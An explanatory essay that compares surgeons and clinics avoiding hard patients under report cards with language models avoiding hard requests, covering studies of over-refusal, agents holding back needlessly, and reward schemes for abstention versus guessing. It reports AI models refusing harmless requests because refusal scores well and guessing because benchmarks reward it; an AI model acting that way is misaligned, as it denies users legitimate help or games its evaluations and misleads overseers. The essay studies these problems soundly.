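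All the extra bypass surgery went to healthier patients. Their rate of readmission for heart failure fell by about 0.2 percentage points, while the rate for sicker patients rose by about 2.1 points. The overall rate was 9.4%. Hospital spending on the average patient rose by about 4%, and both groups waited longer for treatment.

The report cards also brought a benefit. Heart attack patients within each hospital became more alike in severity, which suggests that patients were going to hospitals suited to them. Sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, where the average severity of heart attack patients rose by about 15% relative to the two states' other hospitals. If teaching hospitals treat very sick people better, some patients gained. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

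Dranove and colleagues also repeated their analysis on bypass patients alone, as the New York studies had done, and found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. The report cards therefore look like a success among people who had the operation but a failure among people who had a heart attack, even though the data are the same. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths among bypass patients to healthier patients rather than better surgery.

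That attribution is less certain than the evidence of selection. Only 16% of elderly heart attack patients had a bypass in 1994. If better surgery had cut the death rate among bypass patients by one percentage point, the rate among all elderly heart attack patients would have fallen by about 0.16 points, which is too little for this study to detect. So surgeons may well have improved while sicker patients lost out.

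The size of the harm is also a little hard to explain. Sicker patients had about as many bypasses as before, and their angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points, but their readmissions for heart failure rose by more than that. Something else must have contributed, because the missing angioplasties could not account for the whole rise even if each had led to a readmission. Dranove and colleagues suggest delays, a general caution about invasive treatment, and changes in practice that they could not observe. The numbers fit better when the comparison group includes only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. Sicker patients' bypass rate then fell by about one point and their angioplasty rate by about two, while their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 1.5.

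The evidence that sicker patients suffered is stronger than the evidence that patients suffered on average. In another check, Dranove and colleagues allowed for New York and Pennsylvania having followed their own trend since 1987, and the average rise in heart failure readmissions disappeared. Healthier patients did better by about 0.6 points and sicker ones did worse by about 1.6, which nearly cancel out overall. Since only two states had these report cards, some other change in those states in the early 1990s could also have produced part of the result.

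The study also covers four years at most. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might give up bypass surgery and others might invest in getting better. Dranove and colleagues think these long-run benefits could be large.

### Scoring everyone who has the illness

One way to discourage selection is to score everyone who has the illness, including those who never have the operation. In the example, the death rate would then be 2.9% if the surgeon operates on all 100 patients and 4.9% if she declines ten of them, so declining would hurt her score. (The developer of a language model faces a similar choice over whether a refused request still counts.)

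California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness rather than by operation. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that surgery there had shifted towards healthier patients, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards. This evidence is only suggestive, because California's report card took effect in the last year of the study and both states used cruder data than New York did.

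A score that covers everyone with the illness depends on much besides surgery, so it is a weaker measure of any one surgeon's performance. Someone also has to decide who is responsible for a patient who had no operation. Responsibility is easier to assign to a hospital that admitted the patient than to a surgeon who saw her once and advised against operating, so such a score probably works better for hospitals than for individual surgeons.

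Comparisons of hospital readmission rates need risk adjustment because some hospitals serve sicker populations than others. Since October 2012, America's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has penalised hospitals when too many Medicare patients return within 30 days. It covers four illnesses and two kinds of operation, and adjusts for patients' characteristics and recorded diagnoses. But it counts only patients in traditional Medicare, the government-run plan. The share of beneficiaries enrolled in Medicare Advantage instead rose from 19% in 2007 to 54% in 2025.

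Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, argue that the growth of Medicare Advantage has biased the penalties. People who choose Medicare Advantage tend to be healthier than their recorded diagnoses suggest. Where many of them have left traditional Medicare, the patients who remain are sicker in ways the penalty formula doesn't account for, so it attributes their extra readmissions to the hospital.

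Chopra and colleagues recalculated the penalties of 3,203 hospitals for 2019 to 2022, using each hospital's share of Medicare Advantage patients as a stand-in for unrecorded severity. The 20% of hospitals with the lowest share would have paid about $30,700 a year more on average, and the 20% with the highest share about $26,900 less. The correction would have redistributed about $284 million a year, more than half of all penalties. Since 2019 the scheme has compared hospitals with others that treat a similar proportion of poor patients, but this did not help because poverty and Medicare Advantage membership are only loosely related.

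The estimate depends on treating the Medicare Advantage share as a sign of sicker patients rather than worse hospitals. Chopra and colleagues controlled for hospital size, teaching status and county characteristics, but they could not directly observe how sick patients were. The original penalties were also almost unrelated to the Medicare Advantage share, with a correlation of about 0.03, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model.

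The bias in the study arises from patients' choice of insurance, and a hospital that accepted everyone could still be penalised because of it. The study contains no evidence that hospitals avoided anyone, but a hospital that noticed the bias would have a reason to avoid patients who look healthier under the formula than they are.

### Letting practices exclude patients

The QOF lets family practices decide, within rules, which patients to leave out of a target. The scheme called this exception reporting. A practice could exclude a patient who had recently joined, who did not follow the treatment, or for whom the drug was unsuitable. Boeckxstaens, De Smedt and colleagues (2011), in *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework*, describe exception reporting as a safeguard, because the scheme would otherwise encourage doctors to prefer healthy, uncomplicated patients.

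Exclusions protect patients, because without them a doctor would earn money by pressing a drug on someone who had refused it or could not tolerate it. They also protect practices that accept such patients, so practices have less reason to turn them away.

But the practice that excludes a patient also gets the money. On the blood pressure indicator described earlier, a practice that controls the blood pressure of 70 patients out of 100 earns about £5,800. If it excludes ten of the thirty who missed the target, its score rises to 70 out of 90, or 78%, and it earns nearly £1,500 more, though nobody's blood pressure is any lower.

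Tim Doran and colleagues, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Pay for Performance Programs in the United Kingdom* (2009), found that the median practice excluded 6% of patients in the scheme's first year. The exclusion rate was the strongest predictor of a practice's reported achievement, which rose by 0.31% for each extra 1% of patients excluded. A few practices seemed to have reached high scores by excluding large numbers of patients, and 1% of practices excluded more than 15%.

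Even honest exclusions raise a practice's score, because patients who refuse treatment or can't tolerate it would usually have missed the target. The link between exclusions and achievement therefore does not prove that practices cheated.

*Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (Doran, Fullwood and colleagues, 2008) was more reassuring than earlier work, reporting generally low exclusion rates and "little evidence of widespread gaming". Patients' characteristics, such as gender and social position, explained only 2.7% of the variation in exclusions. This is good evidence that practices were not systematically excluding the poor, but weaker evidence against gaming, because a practice that wanted the money would exclude patients who had missed the target, whatever their social position. A better test would compare practices just below the upper threshold,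 which gain from one more exclusion, with those already above it, which gain nothing.

*Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes*, by Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, reports a median exclusion rate of 2.7% across 8,229 English practices in 2008–9. The median rate for exclusions because patients refused to take part was only 0.44%, so most exclusions probably had other reasons.

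Even when few patients are excluded overall, some groups may be excluded more often than others. Holdroyd, McCann and colleagues (2025) brought together 14 earlier reviews in *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*. They report that practices were slightly more likely to exclude patients who were older, less affluent or had several illnesses, and that excluded patients were more likely to die within the following year. Doctors may have excluded people who were already dying, for whom a cholesterol target hardly matters, or excluded patients may have received worse care. Either could explain the higher death rate, so that rate alone doesn't show whether exclusions protect patients.

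Boeckxstaens and colleagues also object that exclusions keep a practice from losing money over difficult patients but don't pay it for the extra work those patients need. A practice in a poor area can therefore treat everyone fairly, exclude patients only for proper reasons, and still earn too little for its work.

Exclusions also reduce the number of patients a practice must treat successfully to reach the scheme's upper thresholds. If a practice excludes ten patients out of 100 and must meet the target for 85% of the rest to receive full payment, it needs to succeed with only 77 of the original 100. *Mind the gap* (2008) argues that once a practice has excluded unsuitable patients, the upper threshold should be 100%, so that it always has a reason to treat one more. The drawback is that the practice could also keep gaining from exclusions until every remaining patient had met the target,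 whereas at present it gains nothing from further exclusions once it is above 85%.

### Choosing clients in addiction treatment

Organisations that control their own admissions can be more selective than a family practice. A job-training agency that earns a bonus for each trainee who finds work earns the most by enrolling people who would have found work anyway. An addiction clinic whose funding depends on its clients' recovery gets the most funding by admitting people with mild addictions.

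Maine introduced a contract of the second kind in the early 1990s, tying clinics' budgets to how well treatment went. *Selection Incentives in a Performance-Based Contracting System* (Shen, 2003) compared outpatient clients funded by the state's Office of Substance Abuse with a control group on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. After the contract began, the share of clients with the most severe problems fell by 7% in the Office-funded group and rose by 2% in the Medicaid group. Shen concludes that the contract gave clinics a financial reason to treat clients with less severe problems.

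The clients who disappeared from outpatient clinics may still have received treatment elsewhere. Lu, Ma and Yuan (2003), in *Risk selection and matching in performance-based contracting*, also studied Maine and found that the contract increased referrals and improved the match between how ill clients were and how intensive their treatment was. They also estimated an increase in dumping, or turning clients away, but chance could explain it. If outpatient clinics sent severe cases to programmes better equipped for them, some of the change that Shen measured was good for clients. As with the heart attack patients who moved to teaching hospitals, we need to know where people went before we can call the change a distortion.

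A later contract in Maine seems to have caused no selection. *Incentives in a public addiction treatment system* (Stewart, Reif and colleagues, 2018) used records of 38,932 clients to compare programmes with and without the incentives, before and after the contract began. Clients became more severely ill over time in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

The contract may have been too weak to change much, since it rewarded shorter waiting times and yet waits grew longer in both groups. Speed also differs from recovery as a target, because a severely addicted client need not take longer to admit than anyone else. So this result doesn't contradict Shen's as directly as it seems to, and it may even support using measures on which hard cases can do as well as easy ones.

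### Reviews that found no selection

Reviews of payment schemes disagree about how common it is for providers to select patients by risk. Wagenschieber and Blunck (2024), in *Impact of reimbursement systems on patient care*, summarised 34 reviews covering 971 studies. Some of the reviews reported that pay for performance had led to such selection, while others found no evidence of it.

Some of the reassurance comes from studies that were not designed to find selection. Carlo, Benson and colleagues reviewed evaluations of 17 American payment schemes for mental health and addiction care in *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health* (2020). Evaluators had checked only eight of the schemes for selection or false reporting. Boeckxstaens and colleagues found a similar gap in 27 studies of the QOF, none of which compared people who used general practice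 with people who did not. Nearly everyone in Britain is registered with a practice, so the gap probably matters less there than it would for a surgeon or clinic that can turn patients away. But some groups, such as homeless people, struggle to register, and a study based on practices' records can't count those who are not registered.

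## Refusal as a way to avoid hard requests

Training on a harmlessness score can lead a language model to refuse hard requests, much as surgeons can protect their scores by turning away hard patients. Many of these requests are innocent but sound alarming. For example, a parent whose toddler has just found a packet of paracetamol might ask how many tablets would poison the child. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a request it could have answered safely.

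### Why refusing scores so well

A refusal almost never contains anything harmful, so a grader that looks only for harm gives it full marks nearly every time. A good answer to the parent has to mention doses and poisoning, and now and then the grader will mark it unsafe by mistake. Suppose this happens once in a hundred times. Refusing then earns 1.00 on average, and answering well earns 0.99. A policy that refuses with probability p earns

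$$p \times 1.00 + (1-p) \times 0.99 = 0.99 + 0.01p$$

which is highest when p = 1. If only safety counts, a grader error of one in a million would put the maximum in the same place.

The grader's error rate affects how quickly training moves the model toward refusing. Suppose the training program draws seven good answers and one refusal, which the grader never marks unsafe. About 93% of the time, the grader passes all eight, every score equals the average, and nothing changes. In the other 7%, the grader marks at least one good answer unsafe, and the update makes that answer less probable and the refusal more probable.

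A KL penalty limits the drift, but perhaps not by much. At the maximum of the penalised objective given earlier, the odds of refusing are $e^{0.01/\beta}$ times those of the starting model. If the starting model refuses the parent 5% of the time, the trained one refuses 5.5% of the time when β is 0.1, 12.5% when it is 0.01, and 99.9% when it is 0.001. A training run may stop well short of these rates, but small penalties are used in practice. Kim and Kumar (2026) used a coefficient of 0.001 in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, though their score also covered helpfulness. In the example, any bonus above 0.01 for a useful answer would make answering score higher than refusing.

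Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on refusals of 100 harmful prompts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on more harmful prompts, mixed with problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. In another version, they added harmless prompts that look harmful and rewarded the model for recognising them as harmless and answering them well.

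| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 52% |
| After safety training | 47.7% | 99% |
| After safety training that also rewarded answers to harmless prompts | 22.3% | 96% |

Although the mathematics and coding problems gave the model plenty of practice at answering, it came to refuse nearly half of the harmless prompts that looked harmful. The initial fine-tuning on refusals may explain part of the increase. But on a wider set of safety tests, that step alone raised the model's average score only from 44 to 50, compared with 93 after the full training, so the reward probably caused most of the change. Rewarding answers halved the false refusals and lowered the safety score by about three points. The model still refused almost five times as many harmless prompts as it had at the start.

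### From evasive answers to tests of over-refusal

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant on people's judgements of which answers were more helpful or less harmful. The raters often favoured evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant became prone to dodging sensitive questions. Later that year Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and a model, instead of people, judges which answers are less harmful. One aim was to train an assistant that explains its objections to a request instead of evading it.

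Partial answers remain common. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models a set of protein-design tasks, and 15.8% of the responses addressed the task but left out something substantial. Some of these omissions may be sensible caution, since two thirds of the prompts involved toxins or proteins from dangerous pathogens.

In 2023 attention turned to models that refused requests because of a single word. Besides the Linux case described earlier, Lambert reproduces a reply in which Claude 2.1 refused to explain how to "kill" Python processes on a server, saying it should not recommend harming them. XSTest, which dates from the same year, consists of 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories, worded to resemble unsafe requests. Weidener and colleagues call it the first test dedicated to over-refusal. In August 2026, for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour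 in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the prompts from ten public test sets, including XSTest. The models refused very few of the prompts from the classic over-refusal tests.

OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. It tested 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to over-refuse more. Some providers also run a separate filter alongside the model. Jordan separately logged the prompts that such filters blocked and those that the models refused. A better training reward might reduce the models' refusals, but it would not change what the filters block.

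Good results on the older tests may overstate the improvement, because developers can train on public tests or very similar prompts. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 new biology tasks in 2026, each in three versions with the same scientific question but a different target protein. The target was a harmless human protein in one version, a protein from a serious pathogen in another, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism in the third. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, depending on the model.

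Newer models were not always better at distinguishing dangerous tasks from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless versions from its rate on the most dangerous ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, this difference was 65% smaller than for earlier versions, although it refused no more of the dangerous tasks. One weakness of the measure is that it counts every refusal in the dangerous group as correct, even though those tasks also came with a legitimate research purpose.

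Models also over-refuse when they act as agents on a user's behalf. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead with an action, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. The test had 51 scenarios for excessive caution and only 25 for excessive boldness. This imbalance could account for some of the gap, but probably not for a ratio of 28 to 1.

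### Refusing the wrong people

If a model reacts to words rather than meaning, it will refuse many people who mean no harm. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How can I steal someone's heart?" Suppose 1,000 people ask about toxic doses and five of them intend to poison someone. A model that refuses them all thwarts at most five people and fails 995, including any parent whose child has just swallowed something. The harm score improves because of the five refusals and doesn't count the other 995. Such a model may also answer harmful requests, since people can often word them blandly.

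Graders can worsen a model's tendency to avoid hard requests by refusing if they give credit for the wording of a refusal. They may learn to do this from their training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined one such training set, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful".

However, current models' refusals depend on more than whether a topic is alarming. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusal disappeared in 263 cases. These refusals therefore depended a good deal on what the answer would have provided, which is closer to what a sensible person would consider.

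### Rewarding a model for thinking about harm

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This should reduce over-refusal, because the model can work out what an alarming question is about before deciding whether to answer it. But Kim and Kumar argue that the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a response already determined.

Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models and used an automatic moderation classifier to score how harmful the reasoning and the final answers were. Most of the reasoning stayed close to harmless. When it turned harmful, the answer tended to as well. They conclude that the models either avoid the dangerous reading of a prompt or follow it and fail to recover.

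This is weak evidence that the reasoning merely rubber-stamps a decision already made. Kim and Kumar acknowledge that the prompts were not ambiguous, and when a request is plainly harmful, a developer would want some safe reasoning followed by a refusal. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about how the models would handle the parent's question. And if harmful reasoning tends to precede harmful answers, the reasoning may well be influencing those answers. A more direct test would be to change the reasoning on an ambiguous prompt and see whether the decision changes.

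Their training method is worth considering even if the diagnosis is wrong. It uses competing rewards, which pay for harmful reasoning and for a safe answer in the same response. Write z for the reasoning, y for the answer and M for the classifier's highest harmfulness score. On harmful prompts, the rewards are

$$r_h(z) = \min\big(M(z),\,0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - M(y)$$

Half of the training prompts are harmless. On those, the score averages a general measure of answer quality with a judge's verdict on whether the model refused. Kim and Kumar hope that a model that is used to thinking through the harmful reading of a request will be better at telling when that reading doesn't apply.

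The two rewards were first added together, and the sum was applied to the whole response. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts got worse. When responses with perfectly safe answers were then excluded from updates, the reasoning became less harmful over time, the opposite of what the reward was meant to encourage.

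The approach that worked applied each reward only to its own part of the response.

| Response | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the harmful reading, then refuses | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Refuses without considering it | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Considers the harmful reading, then complies | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The summed reward for the response that complies is 0.43 below the average for the three responses, so an update based on the sum discourages both its reasoning and its answer. With separate rewards, its reasoning is 0.1 above average and its answer is 0.53 below, so the update can encourage the reasoning and discourage the answer.

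Kim and Kumar called the resulting model SEAR and compared it with two baselines trained from the same starting model on the same prompts, and with TARS-7B, a larger model from earlier work. The score combines safety on harmful prompts with the share of harmless prompts that sound alarming but that the model did not refuse.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Small model, reward for the answer only | 0.892 |
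| Small model, competing rewards added together | 0.910 |
| Small model, competing rewards kept separate (SEAR) | 0.930 |
| TARS-7B | 0.909 |

About half of SEAR's advantage over the answer-only baseline came from adding a reward for harmful reasoning, and the other half came from keeping the two rewards apart. These differences are modest. Kim and Kumar trained each small model four times but averaged the four sets of weights into one model before testing, so the scores don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

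The combined score can also stay fairly high when one of the two rates is low. It is the quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the two squared rates), so a model that refused everything would still get 0.71. SEAR's 0.930 could mean 93% on both counts, or about 99% for safety and 87% for compliance. Kim and Kumar state that SEAR over-refused less than the other models they compared, but the combined score alone doesn't show how much of its lead came from refusing less.

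The result also doesn't establish why the method helped. The reward for harmful reasoning applies only to harmful prompts, and no part of it rewards the model for weighing two readings of an ambiguous prompt. The improvement on ambiguous prompts fits Kim and Kumar's explanation, but it could have another cause.

Another objection is that the reasoning itself may contain something dangerous. Sun and colleagues treat this as a failure even if the final answer is a refusal, and one of their rewards penalises malicious content in both the reasoning and the answer. Kim and Kumar care mainly about the final answer. Their position is easier to defend for a product that hides the reasoning than for an open model whose users can read it.

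### A second model that gives feedback

Zhang and colleagues add a second model instead. Both models start as copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The first drafts a reply, and the second judges whether it is unsafe or an over-refusal. If it is either, the second model writes advice and the first revises the reply once.

The answering model receives a reward of 1 for a reply that is safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's reward is the change in that score between draft and revision, so it receives +1 for advice that turns a needless refusal into a safe answer and −1 for advice that turns a good draft into a bad one. This reward applies only if the feedback model judged the draft correctly. In an early stage of training, it also receives a separate reward for correct judgements.

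The table gives average rates on prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers and on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The safety filter is a separate classifier that replaces any exchange it flags as unsafe with a refusal.

| System | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model trained with the answering reward | 12.2% | 8.6% |
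| The same trained model with a safety filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two models, no training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Two models, trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter made answers safer but increased over-refusal, both before and after training. It added 6.3 points of over-refusal to the trained model and 4.1 to the original. We would expect this difference if the trained model answered harmless requests that the original refused even without the filter.

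Most of the fall in over-refusal came from the reward rather than the second model. Training a single model with the same reward cut the rate from 25.7% to 8.6%, and adding the second model lowered it by only one more percentage point. The second model reduced unsafe answers far more, from 12.2% to 3.7%. A developer who mainly wants fewer needless refusals could get most of the benefit by giving them a score of zero, without running a second model.

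But a grader can score a needless refusal zero only if it can identify harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained on existing collections of harmful and harmless prompts, so someone had already sorted most of them. For a request like the parent's, where the purpose is unclear, a grader could easily make the same mistake as the model.

The average also combines very different results from two tests of over-refusal. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the rate fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. On harmless prompts from FORTRESS, a test concerned with national security and public safety, it fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%. Training had used other OR-Bench prompts. The FORTRESS rate had little room to fall, so that result gives little evidence either way about whether the method works on unfamiliar prompts.

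The content of the feedback seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues also gave the original model a stock sentence, based on the correct verdict, that told it either to avoid unsafe content or to stop over-refusing. This cut unsafe answers to 7.0% but left over-refusal at 16.6%. They suggest that a model told to answer a request that still looks risky will often refuse again unless it is also told why answering is safe. The trained feedback model intervened on only 6.7% of everyday requests, so it should add little overhead in normal use.

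### How far the comparison with patients holds

Refusing a request, like declining an operation, reduces coverage and keeps a hard case from worsening a score. But a surgeon's death rate leaves out declined patients, while a model's harm score counts refused requests as successes. A model could therefore get a perfect safety record by refusing every request, whereas a surgeon who declined every patient would have no death rate at all.

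Scoring surgeons on everyone who has the illness, including patients they don't treat, discourages them from turning patients away. The same remedy doesn't work for a harm score, which already covers every request and still rewards refusal because it leaves out what the refused user lost. The developer has to score that loss separately, for instance by counting a needless refusal as a failure, as Zhang and colleagues did.

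Some refusals are right in both settings. A surgeon who declines too dangerous an operation is protecting the patient, but a model that refuses a dangerous request is often protecting other people, so the user's disappointment doesn't mean the refusal was wrong. The lowest refusal rate is therefore not the best one. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse, and tried each of them five times. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of the 75 attempts. Models like these could look excellent on a test that contains only harmless prompts.

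A model can also respond in ways between answering in full and refusing, such as giving only the safe part of an answer. Some developers now reward this approach, which they call safe-completions. Surgeons sometimes have intermediate options too, such as a less invasive procedure, but a model has them for almost any request and can use them with almost no difficulty.

The largest difference may be how easily a refused user can go elsewhere. One model refused nearly every time when given biology tasks that other models almost never refused, so a researcher with access to several models can probably find one that will help. A patient with a failing heart can't find an alternative so quickly. Easy switching makes needless refusals less harmful, but it also makes justified ones less protective, because a person with bad intentions can switch too. Some users can't switch, however. A customer using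 a company's chatbot gets the model the company picked, and in an automated laboratory workflow a single refusal can stop the whole process.

No one knows how often refused users find an answer elsewhere, give up or come to harm. Hospitals and Medicare kept records of heart attack patients who never had surgery, so Dranove and colleagues could follow them. The experiments on over-refusal used test prompts that didn't come from real users, so there was no one to follow.

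## Setting the reward for "I don't know"

A language model can avoid a hard factual question by saying "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, just as it can avoid an alarming request by refusing. The goal is truthfulness, and the usual proxy is a count of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A model that always abstains never hallucinates, but it is useless. How often a model guesses depends a good deal on how the reward for abstaining compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers.

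### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A model with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average by answering, which is more than zero when p is above L/(1 + L). If abstaining earns a instead of 0, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{a+L}{1+L}$$

The table applies this rule to three questions that a model would get right with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

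| Scoring | Cut-off | Questions worth answering | Expected right answers | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only (L = 0, a = 0) | 0 | All three | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| L = 1, a = 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| L = 3, a = 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| L = 1, a = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The last two rows, a heavier penalty for errors and a bonus for abstaining, are the same scheme in different units. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward in the bottom row and doubling the results gives 1, 0 and −3, the rewards in the row above. The subtraction changes nothing because the training loop described earlier compares each response with the average for its prompt. The doubling only makes the reward count for more against the KL penalty.

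Raising L from 0 to 1 gives up 0.3 right answers to avoid 0.7 wrong ones. Raising it from 1 to 3 gives up another 0.6 right answers to avoid 0.4 more wrong ones. This second trade makes sense for questions about drug doses, but probably not for a pub quiz.

The rule depends only on the chance of being right, so it can treat an unanswerable question the same as a hard one. An equation with a missing term has no answer, while a model might have a 30% chance of solving a hard problem. At L = 1 the model should abstain on both. But more effort, a search or further training could improve its chance on the hard problem, and wouldn't help with the equation.

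### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep hallucinating because the usual tests reward it. If abstaining and answering wrongly both earn zero, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a blind guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know".

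"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers want good results on these tests, so models end up guessing when they don't know the answer.

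This argument concerns why hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations originate in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. They show that for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the error rate after this stage should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), which comes from rearranging the cut-off formula. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a target of 0.75 gives 3 (the paper prints 2). A model that knows the target can adjust to it, so a single model could do best at every level of caution. The paper recommends adding these targets to established benchmarks because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

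Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the paper he co-wrote as "entirely theoretical". It proves that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker who wants a high score, but not that today's models guess for this reason. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's announcement of the paper, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than before. So developers can apparently reduce hallucinations even if the benchmarks don't change.

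The argument also explains guessing better than false confidence, because a grader that checks only the date would give the same mark to "10 September" and to "probably 10 September, but I'm guessing". Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, since some errors are much worse than others. A single value of L penalises a date that is off by a day as heavily as a fatal dose.

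Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether models respond to a stated penalty. They gave 11 leading models of the time questions in mathematics, medicine and science, allowed them to abstain, and told them they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model that is wrong 10% of the time loses about nine points per question, while one that always abstains scores zero.

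That seems to count against stating the penalty as a remedy, but these models had probably had little training in following such instructions. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to change so that developers have a reason to provide that training.

### Penalising, ignoring or rewarding abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *TruthRL* that right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing. They trained two small open models on factual questions, using either a right-or-wrong reward that counted abstentions as wrong or a three-way reward with L = 1. They also varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a test of factual questions, when the model was given retrieved documents.

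| Training reward | Cut-off | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right or wrong only | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. An abstention scores the same as a wrong answer and worse than a right one, so no update favours it. With retrieved documents, wrong answers still fell slightly because the model also got better at finding right ones. Without retrieved documents, wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 57.2%.

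Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 mainly removed wrong answers, which accounted for 7.5 points of the 8.6-point rise in abstentions. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 added another 9.7 points of abstention, but 6.1 of those points replaced right answers. This is roughly what the rule predicts. When the cut-off moves from 0.5 to 0.75, the model should stop answering questions that it gets right between half and three quarters of the time, and about 63% of the answers lost in this step were right.

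Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining. But they judge models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which uses the same weights as that reward, including zero for an abstention. If an abstention is worth half a point to users, the model trained with a bonus for abstaining scores 51.6 and the one trained with zero scores 49.2. If an abstention is worth minus half a point, the model trained with zero scores 25.2 and the one trained with that penalty scores 23.1. Zero is a reasonable default, but developers can't use the comparison to determine what an abstention is worth.

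The number of right answers lost to abstention also varies between tests. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, replacing right-or-wrong training with the neutral reward cut wrong answers from 37.0% to 14.9%, but it also cut right answers from 62.9% to 52.3%.

### Raising the penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues kept the reward for abstaining at zero and varied the penalty for wrong answers, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their main experiment used logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. They trained a separate copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model at each of six penalties.

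With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. At L = 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. At L = 20, where the cut-off is about 0.95, it abstained on every puzzle. At L = 10, it was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but that rate fell to 10% by step 300. A developer who had stopped the run early would have concluded that a penalty of 10 was unusable.

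They repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered right answers by only about one percentage point. Raising the penalty to 10 cut wrong answers further, to 2.75%, but right answers fell from 87.6% to about 63%. The higher penalty still gives a better result if an error really is ten times as bad as a right answer is good. With one point for each right answer and minus ten for each wrong one, the model trained with a penalty of 10 scores about 35 points per hundred questions, compared with about 25 for the model trained with a penalty of 1.

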